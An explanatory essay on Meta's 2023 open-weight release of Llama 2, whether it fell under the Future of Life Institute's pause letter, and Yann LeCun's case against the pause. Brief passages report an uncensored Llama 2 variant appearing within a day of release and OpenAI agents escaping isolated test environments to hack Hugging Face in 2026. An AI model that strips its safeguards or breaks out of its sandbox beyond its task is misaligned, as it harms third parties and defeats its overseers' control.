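# Meta's open release of Llama 2 and the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause

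## The pause letter and the release of Llama 2

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, published a letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model, was then about a week old. On 18 July 2023, with two months of the proposed pause left, Facebook's owner, Meta, released Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download and almost any company could use free of charge. The letter was not binding, and it asked labs to stop training certain models, not to stop releasing them. The release was therefore not necessarily an act of defiance, although Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had publicly rejected FLI's call. A lab could also comply with the letter without being influenced by it.

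### The letter and its signatories

FLI's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their builders, could understand or reliably control. It called for a pause that would start immediately, be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors". It said governments should impose a moratorium if labs could not arrange this quickly.

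The labs were to spend the six months working with independent experts on shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked policymakers for measures including new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, and watermarking systems to help trace synthetic content and "model leaks". The mention of leaks is the closest the letter comes to addressing who may hold a copy of a model. The signatories said they did not want a pause on AI development in general. FLI repeated this nine days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), saying that the call was aimed at "a very small pool of actors" and did not affect systems already on the market.

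According to the same FAQs, FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several AI-focused NGOs and with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner at the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. The other signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. Somebody shared the text on social media before the embargo ended, and some people maliciously added names to the list before FLI improved its checks. Semafor reported over 1,100 names on the morning of 29 March, when the letter reached the news. FLI counted 27,565 by 5 May and, in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), more than 30,000 by September. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed, as did several researchers at Google's AI lab, DeepMind.

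Emad Mostaque's signature is especially relevant to Llama 2 because his company, Stability AI, made a business of releasing open models, including the image generator Stable Diffusion. He said on Twitter, as Semafor reported, that he did not agree with everything in the letter, but that the pace of the race was unsafe for something its creators regarded as a possible existential risk. Seven weeks later, he opened Stability AI's written comments to a US Senate subcommittee (Stability AI, 2023) by recalling that he was one of the few AI chief executives to have joined the letter, then urged the senators to "vigorously promote openness in AI". He evidently saw no contradiction, and there was none on the letter's wording, since Stability AI's first open language models had three and seven billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's older GPT-3.

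### Parameters, weights and compute

A language model takes in text, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and repeats this until it has produced a reply. It uses billions of adjustable numbers called parameters; a "7B" model has seven billion. Stability AI likened parameters to settings that are adjusted during training, as the model processes huge amounts of text, until its predictions match that text. Strictly, the weights are the parameters that set how strongly one node of the network is connected to another, but "the weights" usually means all the learned numbers.

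Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows with the number of parameters and training tokens. The Future of Life Institute treated it as a good proxy for how powerful a model is, and suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some compute threshold.

In 2023, most leading AI companies kept their models' weights on their own servers and let customers use the models through a website or a programming interface. This let the companies change a model, monitor how people used it, or cut off a user's access. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately and alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The developer has no practical way to recall the copies.

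### The first LLaMA and its leak

Meta had only partly opened Llama 2's predecessor. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, announced models of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters under a noncommercial licence. Academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research labs could apply for the weights, and Meta would decide case by case. Meta said it set these limits partly to prevent misuse.

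The limits held for about a week. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the leak to 3 March, when somebody posted a file-sharing link on the forum 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had tried to get round the approval process, and that it still thought its strategy balanced "responsibility and openness". It also sent takedown requests, including at least one to the code-hosting site GitHub on copyright grounds. By the date on FLI's letter, 19 days after the leak, copies of a 65-billion-parameter model were already circulating outside anyone's control.

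In response to the leak, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that Mostaque had addressed, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) was angry in tone, but they granted that outsiders with full access to a model can find flaws that closed systems hide, and that open models could keep a few large firms from dominating the field. They also warned that an open model is hard to correct after release, because bad actors will always have it, whereas a company can update a centralised model when abuse appears. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son in need of money, and LLaMA complied. They accused Meta of having done no meaningful risk assessment, and asked whether it had any policy on when a model should not be available to the public.

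### What Meta released in July

Six weeks after the senators wrote, Meta stopped vetting applicants. On 18 July it published the weights of Llama 2 and announced that the model was free for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023). People who wanted the weights had to give contact details and accept a licence, but no longer had to show that they were researchers. Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA over the previous five months. It counted more than 150,000 download requests for Llama 2 in the first week, according to *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023).

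The models came in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and each size had a base version and a chat version. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta made them. Meta first trained the base models on two trillion tokens of publicly available text, 40% more than for the first LLaMA. A base model continues text and has had no particular training in refusing requests. Meta then made the chat versions by fine-tuning the base models on example conversations, having people compare pairs of answers, and training the models towards the preferred ones. Part of this work was about safety, and Meta also had staff and outside testers attack the chat models with hostile prompts (red-teaming). The chat version therefore partly addressed the senators' complaint about the fake note from a son, but the base version did so much less. Meta published both, with a warning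 that users of the base version should be "particularly cautious".

Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter model but did not release it with the others. Touvron and colleagues explain in a footnote that they had not had enough time to red-team it sufficiently. FLI might have approved of this reason for a delay, but the delay was only a limited kind of pause, since Meta had already finished training the model.

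### The licence, and why critics denied that it was open source

Meta called Llama 2 open source, but its terms are more restrictive than that phrase normally implies. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the models without paying royalties. However, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion. Fortune (2023) noted that this threshold seemed to exclude a few social media rivals, such as Snapchat, with 750 million users. The threshold applies only to that month, so a company that passed it later would not need a separate licence. The agreement also prohibits using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. An acceptable use policy, which is part of the agreement, bans many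 other uses, including fraud, disinformation, malicious code, military applications and the operation of critical infrastructure.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, said that Llama 2's licence did not meet that definition. The definition bars licences from discriminating against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* argued that the 700-million clause breaks the first rule and the use policy breaks the second. The organisation welcomed the wider access and did not object to Meta's wish to hold back competitors, but it thought that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It made the same complaint about Llama 3 a year later.

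The objection is correct as a matter of definition, and "open-weight" is the better term for Meta's release. Touvron and colleagues also did not list the sources of their training data, saying only that they were publicly available and excluded data from Meta's own products. But the dispute matters less for assessing risk than it might seem, because the licence gives Meta grounds to act against users it can identify but does not physically stop a downloader who ignores it.

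### Microsoft's part

Llama 2 was Meta's model, not a joint product with Microsoft, although Meta announced it together with Microsoft on the day of a Microsoft conference. The Llama 2 paper lists every author under Meta's name, and Touvron and colleagues report that they trained the models on Meta's own computing clusters. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, wrote that Microsoft's Azure cloud would continue to "power" Llama 2, which is imprecise at best.

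Microsoft described itself as Meta's "preferred partner" for the release, and its role was to distribute the model. It added the three sizes to Azure's model catalogue, where customers could fine-tune and run them, with Microsoft's content filter on by default. It also promised to optimise Llama for Windows. Amazon's cloud service and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, also offered Llama 2 from the same day.

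Microsoft stood to earn from both Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed model, which FLI had used as the threshold for its pause, because it was also OpenAI's main backer. In January 2023 OpenAI (2023) had announced a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft, its third since 2019, and Confino put the total at $10 billion or more.

### Meta's reasons for openness

Meta gave public-interest reasons for the release and, elsewhere, commercial ones. In its announcement of 18 July, it said that open models would let businesses and researchers work with tools they could not afford to build. It also made the claim most relevant to the pause: "And we believe it's safer." Meta reasoned that a generation of developers would stress-test the models and quickly find and fix problems, and that its own teams would learn from the results. In their paper, Touvron and colleagues added that open release spreads expertise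 beyond the big technology companies and spares others the cost of repeating the training.

Meta supported the safety claim with an analogy to its earlier open software and with general experience, but offered no measurement of harms found or prevented. The argument is also stronger for future models than for the one already released. If outsiders discover a flaw, Meta can correct the next version, but people who hold the old weights may keep using them. The senators had made this point in June. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had gone further in March, saying in an interview that Confino quotes that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise".

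Zuckerberg gave the business reason on a call with investors in April. If Meta helped to create an open ecosystem, he said in remarks quoted by The Stack, much of the industry would standardise on its tools and improve them, which would help keep Meta's products at the leading edge. Meta therefore had a commercial reason to publish Llama 2 whether or not the safety argument was right. On the same call, Zuckerberg said he hoped to make later work "even more open" than LLaMA. This was in the second month of the pause FLI had asked for, so Meta wanted a wider release by then.

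### Order of events in 2023

- 24 February: Meta offers LLaMA to approved researchers.
- 3 March: LLaMA's weights appear on 4chan.
- 22 March: date of FLI's letter, and start of the six-month window.
- 29 March: the letter reaches the news.
- 13 May: Mostaque defends open models to the Senate subcommittee.
- 6 June: Blumenthal and Hawley write to Zuckerberg about the leak.
- 18 July: Meta releases Llama 2.
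- 22 September: the six-month window ends.

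## Whether Llama 2 fell under the letter's terms

Llama 2 did not fall under the letter's terms. FLI asked labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" and never defined the phrase, but Llama 2 was much less powerful than GPT-4 by any reasonable definition. Test scores are the firmest evidence of this, because OpenAI published GPT-4's scores but kept its size and training compute secret.

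OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", but no other lab could check from published facts whether its next model would be larger than GPT-4 or use more compute. One question in FLI's FAQs includes the complaint that "we don't even know" what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. FLI answered by suggesting a compute threshold but did not propose a number.

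### Size

At the top of the same FAQs, FLI describes its call as a pause on training models "larger than GPT-4", which most naturally refers to the number of parameters. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters, two-fifths as many as GPT-3. Llama 2 was therefore smaller than GPT-4 unless OpenAI made GPT-4 much smaller than GPT-3, which is unlikely.

Parameter count is a poor guide to a model's power, however. Google's PaLM, from 2022, had 540 billion parameters, nearly eight times as many as Llama 2, yet Touvron and colleagues report that Llama 2 matched or beat it on almost all the benchmarks they compared. If FLI had meant only parameter count, a lab could have trained a small model on far more text, surpassed GPT-4 and still complied with the letter. FLI probably used "larger" loosely to mean trained with more compute, which it had suggested as a proxy for power.

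### Training compute

Meta published enough about Llama 2 for outsiders to work out its training compute in two ways. The first is to count the operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to methods from a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains the usual rule. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as many. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for every token:

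6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The second way starts from the hardware. Touvron and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter model took 1,720,320 hours of processing on Nvidia's A100 chips. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second at the numerical precision normally used for training. At that speed, the chips would have performed about 1.93 × 10²⁴ operations, so the first calculation implies that they achieved about 43% of their peak. Training runs always fall short of the peak because chips have to wait for memory and for one another. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large runs, so the two methods agree. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the next generation of models, is consistent with both. It describes a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP as "almost 50×" the largest Llama 2, which implies about 8 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama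 2.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 25 times as much as training the largest Llama 2 model. All four sizes of Llama 2, including the 34-billion-parameter model that Meta didn't release, took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP combined, a fourteenth of the estimate for GPT-4. These totals leave out the fine-tuning of the chat models, but for the largest model to match GPT-4, fine-tuning would have had to take about 24 times as much compute as its original training.

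The GPT-4 figure is the least certain part of this comparison. Epoch AI inferred it from secondhand reports of how many chips OpenAI used and for how long, and classes it as "speculative", a label for estimates that could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction. The bottom of that range would be about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly below Llama 2. Reports from another AI company, Inflection, provide some independent evidence against such a low figure. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, and it had earlier reported 10²⁵ FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2. If Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, as Epoch AI assumes, then GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

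The Future of Life Institute (FLI) itself relied on an Epoch AI estimate during the window, in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments published on 12 April. A chart in the brief shows GPT-4 taking about eight times as much compute as the next model, Google's Minerva. Llama 2 would have been at roughly a third of Minerva's level. FLI evidently had in mind a compute threshold far above anything Meta was training for Llama 2, whatever exact number it might have chosen.

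The compute estimate also suggests that GPT-4 had more parameters than Llama 2. To use 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a model with only 70 billion parameters, OpenAI would have needed about 50 trillion tokens of text, 25 times as many as Meta used, which is much less likely.

### Measured capability

The most direct reading of "more powerful" is that a model can do more things, or do them better. Touvron and colleagues compared their largest base model's scores with those that OpenAI and Google had published for their own models. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, GSM8K of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval of short programming tasks in Python. All scores are percentages.

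| Benchmark | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 540B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K | 56.8 | 57.1 | 56.5 | 92.0 |
| HumanEval | 29.9 | 48.1 | 26.2 | 67.0 |

Llama 2 performed about as well as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older model, on general knowledge and school mathematics, but much worse in programming. GPT-4 was far ahead on all three. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-4 got about 14% of questions wrong and Llama 2 got about 31% wrong.

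Not all of these scores are strictly comparable. OpenAI included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's training data, which probably raised its score on that test. Touvron and colleagues found signs that Llama 2's training data also included some MMLU material, but this seems to have added only about one point to its score. Neither problem comes close to explaining gaps of 17 to 37 points. GPT-4 could also take images as input, whereas Llama 2 handled only text.

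Meta did not dispute the ranking. Its researchers wrote of a "large gap" between Llama 2 and GPT-4, and called GPT-4 "a more capable model" when they used it to judge their chat models' answers. Based on people's ratings of helpfulness and safety, they suggested that the chat version might be a suitable substitute for closed models. But a model can be a suitable substitute for many users without being close to the most powerful one available.

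### Training and release inside the window

Meta kept working on Llama 2 during the six-month window. The model card, a technical summary at the end of the Llama 2 paper, dates training to between January and July 2023. According to the card, the text for the base models ends in September 2022, but some of the fine-tuning data is as recent as July 2023, so Meta was still fine-tuning after 22 March. It is less clear whether Meta was still training the base models then. The paper mentions 2,000 chips in a comparison of Meta's two computing clusters. On that many chips, the 70-billion-parameter run would have taken about five weeks, and Meta could have finished it before FLI published the letter.

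The answer does not affect whether Llama 2 conformed to the letter, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not ask labs to stop training systems below the GPT-4 threshold. FLI also asked researchers to refocus on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". Some of Meta's work on the chat models, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests, fits that description fairly well.

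FLI also did not ask labs to stop releasing models. It complained in the letter of a race to "develop and deploy" ever more powerful systems, but the pause it called for covered only training. FLI's exemption for existing systems did not cover Llama 2, which was not yet on the market in March, but Meta did not need an exemption to release it because the pause did not restrict releases. OpenAI could have published even GPT-4's weights on 23 March without departing from the pause, since doing so required no training.

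### Models that others improved

Others can make an open-weight model more capable after its release, which makes the letter's threshold harder to apply. In late August 2023, when the proposed pause would still have been in effect, Meta released Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 with further training on computer code. Within days, Phind, a startup that makes a programming assistant, fine-tuned two of the 34-billion-parameter models on about 80,000 programming problems with solutions. The resulting models scored 67.6% and 69.5% on HumanEval, compared with the 67% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 in March. The fine-tuning took three hours on 32 chips. That is about 90 chip-hours, or roughly 0.005% of what Meta had used to train the largest Llama 2 model.

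Somebody had used Meta's weights to pass GPT-4 on that one test within six weeks of Llama 2's release, but the test was a weak one. According to The Decoder's *Fine-tuned Meta Code Llama outperforms GPT-4 in key benchmark*, the developers of WizardCoder, a rival fine-tune, retested OpenAI's models at the end of August and got 82% for GPT-4 and 72.5% for GPT-3.5. Phind's models were therefore behind even the current GPT-3.5. WizardCoder scored 73.2%, well short of GPT-4. Phind had also trained its models specifically for programming, whereas FLI's April brief describes the pause as covering attempts to scale up the "size and general capabilities" of the most powerful systems. Beating GPT-4 at one kind of task does not make a specialist model more powerful in that sense.

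Phind's fine-tuning used a negligible amount of compute, and even with Meta's earlier training included, the total was far below the estimate for GPT-4, so the model did not pass the letter's threshold if that is measured in compute. But this small amount of further training raised the score of Meta's Python model by about 16 points, from 53.7%. If somebody had built a generally stronger model than GPT-4 in this way, it would have passed the threshold on capability but not on compute, and FLI would have had to decide which it meant. The letter's wording would also have put the responsibility on whoever did the further training, not on Meta for supplying the weights.

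### Preparing for a stronger model

A lab could also conform to the letter while preparing to surpass GPT-4 later, and Meta seems to have been doing so. On 10 September 2023, twelve days before the window closed, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was working on a system meant to match OpenAI's most advanced model. According to Reuters's summary of the story, *Meta is developing new, more powerful AI system*, Meta expected to start training in early 2024 and intended the system to be several times more powerful than Llama 2. The Decoder's *Meta to release GPT-4 competition as open-source model next year* adds that Meta was equipping its data centres with H100s, Nvidia's newer chips, and that Zuckerberg planned to keep releasing models free of charge. The reports rely on unnamed sources, but Meta later trained Llama 3.1 405B with nearly twice the compute that Epoch AI estimates for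 GPT-4.

Meta's reported plans did not conflict with the letter's wording. The letter asked for a pause on training, not on buying chips, and early 2024 was after the minimum pause had ended. The Journal's sources also described the planned model as "roughly" on par with GPT-4, and the letter covered only more powerful systems.

They fit less well with FLI's April brief, published three weeks after the letter, in which FLI said it had called for labs to pause "until they have protocols in place" to ensure that systems are safe beyond a reasonable doubt. On that reading, six months was only a minimum, and a lab that spent those months preparing for a bigger run was treating the minimum as the whole request. Meta had never agreed to any version of the pause, but this is a better criticism of its conduct than the claim that Llama 2 breached the letter.

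### Audits, leaks and liability

The letter also had wider aims, such as audited safety protocols and the tracking of leaked models. Not all of these were limited to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Llama 2 is harder to reconcile with them than with the pause itself.

*Policymaking in the Pause* is the best guide to what FLI had in mind. It recommends that accredited third parties audit and certify certain AI systems before anyone can deploy them. These include any that are general-purpose, that took large amounts of compute to train, or that will be used where rights or wellbeing are at stake. Llama 2 was general-purpose, so FLI's proposed audits would have applied to it even though the pause did not.

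Meta did some of what an auditor might have asked for, such as including outsiders among its red-teamers and publishing its safety results. But Meta chose the tests and decided whether the results were good enough, which is the arrangement FLI wanted to end. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that they had tested only in English and could not cover every situation, and they tell developers to do their own safety testing before building products on the model. This is sensible advice, but it leaves some of the checking until after release and to people whom Meta does not supervise. Meta broke no rule, because the United States did not require outside assessment of powerful AI systems, as FLI noted in the brief.

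FLI's brief cited the leak of Meta's first LLaMA in March as proof that the danger of leaks was "not a theoretical concern", and noted that Meta had been unable to find out who was responsible. It recommended that governments require watermarks in models. A developer can hide identifying information in the weights, or train the model to respond distinctively to certain inputs, and can then recognise a stolen copy and take legal action against whoever leaked it.

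This remedy is of little use when the developer publishes the weights on purpose. A watermark might help Meta prove that a company was using Llama 2 in breach of its licence, but there would be no leaker to trace. The July release was not a leak, so strictly speaking it did not undermine the tracking of leaks. But people worry about leaks because strangers get copies that the developer cannot control, and Meta had now chosen that outcome for a better model than the one that leaked in March. If FLI was right to worry about the leak, it had at least as much reason to worry about the release. Meta could answer that an open release also gives copies to researchers and honest businesses. That is a real difference, but it does not make the other copies easier to trace.

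The brief's proposals on liability would have affected Meta most. FLI wanted developers of general-purpose systems to be strictly liable for harm, meaning liable even if they had not been careless. It also wanted developers to share liability with the companies deploying their systems where the developer had "explicitly or implicitly authorized" the deployment. Llama 2's licence explicitly authorises commercial use by almost anyone. Under such a law, Meta could have been liable for harm done by thousands of products it had never seen, which would have been a strong reason not to release the weights on those terms.

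### The White House commitments

On 21 July, three days after the release, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments, published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), were the closest the leading labs came to agreeing on shared safety protocols during the proposed pause. The companies promised to test models internally and with outside experts for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking, to share information about risks, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

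These commitments had much the same gap as the letter. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text lists GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. Llama 2 was therefore also outside their scope. Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the promises did not cover any system no more capable than GPT-4. The word "overall" also settles the question raised by Phind's models, at least for the White House text, because a high score in programming alone would not bring a model into scope.

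FLI wanted labs to stop training models stronger than GPT-4, while the White House let them continue if they tested the models and guarded the weights. But the promise to guard weights covers only "proprietary and unreleased" ones. The announcement said that companies would release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre, Fist's colleague at CNAS, called this "a gaping hole", because other people can easily modify a released model to remove its safeguards. He gave the example of Llama 2, saying that an uncensored version of one of its variants had appeared online within a day. Fist thought that many of the commitments would become much less valuable if companies could openly release frontier models, since fine-tuning can bring back behaviour that the developer has trained a model to avoid. The commitments allowed Meta to train a model stronger than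 GPT-4, carry out the promised tests, publish a report on the results, and then release the weights.

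## Yann LeCun's case against the pause

LeCun rejected the pause in the week the letter reached the news. He tweeted, "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise," and later deleted the tweet, according to Yao (2023) in *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI*. He gave his reasons on 7 April 2023 in *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023), an online conversation with Andrew Ng, a deep-learning researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

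By his own account, LeCun influenced the release of Llama 2, though he is not an author of its paper and his views were not Meta's policy. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he said in June 2026 that Meta's leaders had debated every week whether the model should be open. He said that he and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, argued strongly for release, and that Zuckerberg eventually agreed.

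LeCun's case had five main premises. They are largely independent, so somebody could reject one and still oppose the pause.

### Human-level AI is far off and has no blueprint

LeCun had no doubt that machines would one day match or surpass people in every domain, but he expected this to take decades. He thought it premature to discuss how to make such a system safe before anyone had at least a blueprint for it, much as nobody could have designed seat belts before there were cars. Ng added that if human-level AI was 50 years away, a six-month pause now would hardly help.

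As evidence, LeCun pointed to the difference between how machines and people learn. Language models were trained on about a trillion words, which would take a person 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, yet nobody had built a fully self-driving car. He thought people mistook fluent language for intelligence, and that simply making language models bigger would not produce human-level AI.

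Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, signed the letter mainly for other reasons. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he agreed that GPT-4 would not become autonomous. He was more worried about what malicious or careless people could do with such tools and their successors, for example in political disinformation. That danger does not depend on human-level AI, so it remains even if LeCun's premise is correct. Bengio also argued that laws take time to pass, and said he probably would not have signed a year earlier, before progress unexpectedly sped up.

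The premise works better against people whose main fear was losing control of AI. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi shared that fear and supported the letter, but accepted that anyone who thought human-level AI was almost certainly far off probably shouldn't support it. He favored acting early because labs would need practice at cooperating before the danger arrived.

LeCun still holds this view of language models and has left Meta to work on an alternative. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he told Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving after 12 years at the company, and raised a reported $1 billion for his new firm, AMI Labs. He explains the technical argument in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody can do the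 same for every possible next frame of a video, so he thinks this method teaches a machine little about the physical world. He wants to build "world models", which predict what will follow from a given situation and action. A machine could use such a model to search for a series of actions that leads to its goal.

Part of LeCun's forecast now looks wrong. Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, reported that LeCun expected language models to be a passing fad, and in April 2023 LeCun said that they "can't really plan at all". In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem, with the help of Anthropic's language model Claude. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists this proof among several AI-assisted results from the same ten days, including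 proofs that separated major algebraic complexity classes. Work of this kind is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim about planning.

The proof does not settle how far away human-level AI is. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the pause letter, stresses that Alpöge guided the work extensively over months. LeCun's theory also allows for success in mathematics. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can train a system on its own correct answers, and LeCun says that systems that search through many candidate answers are no longer pure language models. In October 2026, before the Riemann proof, he told reporters in Seoul that AI mostly replayed existing human knowledge except in mathematics and software, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). But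 software is a large exception, because AI developers can use better software tools to build the next AI.

Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* that LeCun reacted to the Riemann proof by joking that an AI which still couldn't drive was a funny kind of superintelligence. He used the same driving test in 2023. Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun may still be right about the physical world, but his timeline of "decades" is much harder to defend than it was in 2023, and a system could be dangerous without being able to drive.

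### Governments should regulate products, not research

LeCun said he was "all for regulating products that get in the hands of people", VentureBeat reported. He gave drugs, cars and aircraft as examples of products that governments rightly regulate. He saw no point in regulating research and development, because he thought this would only reduce the knowledge people could use to make AI better and safer.

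But later in the same conversation, he said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research, because the company had turned from an open lab into a business working mostly for Microsoft. He left open whether governments should ever stop product development. FLI's pause would have affected only OpenAI and a few rivals, so by LeCun's description it would mostly have paused product development.

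LeCun could still reply that governments should act when a company offers a product to the public, not when it trains a model. This assumes that a system cannot do much harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay in isolated test environments hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Rules that applied only to finished products would have come too late, because the damage happened during a test.

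Llama 2 was both research and a product, since Meta published a paper about it and licensed it for commercial use. LeCun's principle would therefore allow governments to regulate its release even if they did not regulate its training.

### People who can build capable systems can give them good objectives

LeCun thought it very unlikely that people would be smart enough to build superintelligent machines but not smart enough to give them good objectives. He expected future systems to be designed differently from ChatGPT and easier to control. He also argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as a social species, and that engineers don't need to build this motive into a machine.

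But a machine could do great harm without wanting to dominate anyone, if it effectively pursued a goal its designers had specified badly. Bengio listed "AI systems that are harmful despite the programmers' objectives" among the longer-term risks, though he thought these were harder to predict than disinformation. LeCun may have underestimated this disagreement. In a Facebook exchange quoted in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, he said he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton saw a significant probability of AI killing everyone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the pause letter and warned of catastrophe, but acknowledged that a catastrophe could fall short of extinction.

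Even on LeCun's own interpretation, the Hugging Face incident is awkward for his premise. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that their test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI labs did not understand cybersecurity. If so, OpenAI could build agents capable of breaking into another company but could not give them a task and a test environment that prevented it, whereas LeCun's premise was that these two abilities go together.

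An open-weight release adds another problem, because other people do not have to keep the original developer's objectives. LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. People who have the weights can also fine-tune the models to give such answers, and an uncensored version of one Llama 2 variant appeared within a day.

### Harm shows up in small trials, and the product can be withdrawn

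When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, LeCun said a developer should stop deploying a product if a small trial revealed real harm. He did not think such harm would justify banning all AI research. He said early cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and people made them safer step by step.

Supporters of the pause often cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on containment rules for recombinant DNA research. Ng thought those rules were sensible because even the most powerful governments cannot shut off an escaped pathogen. With AI, he said, governments could pass laws making companies shut down their servers. LeCun similarly said in June that AI would run in "a data center somewhere with an off switch", and that if people realised it wasn't safe, "you just don't build it" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

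This argument is reasonable for ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on servers it controls, but poor for open weights. When Ng made it, copies of the first LLaMA had been circulating for five weeks, and shutting down Meta's servers would not have removed them. In the same conversation, Ng praised Meta's release of LLaMA, and LeCun predicted that people would soon run useful models on modest hardware, perhaps even phones. The blogger thezvi had already written that there was almost no hope of controlling what people built on a model like Llama "in the wild". In July, five weeks after LeCun's remark about the off switch, Meta deliberately gave up that control by releasing Llama 2.

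By Ng's test, a model with released weights is in one respect more like a pathogen than a hosted model is, because no government can be sure of finding every copy. But weights do not spread by themselves, large models need expensive hardware, and a government could still order websites and cloud companies to remove a model. Meta could not, however, carry out LeCun's remedy in full. It could test Llama 2 before release and withdraw its own download page afterwards, but if a harm was discovered only after people outside Meta began using the model, they would already have the weights.

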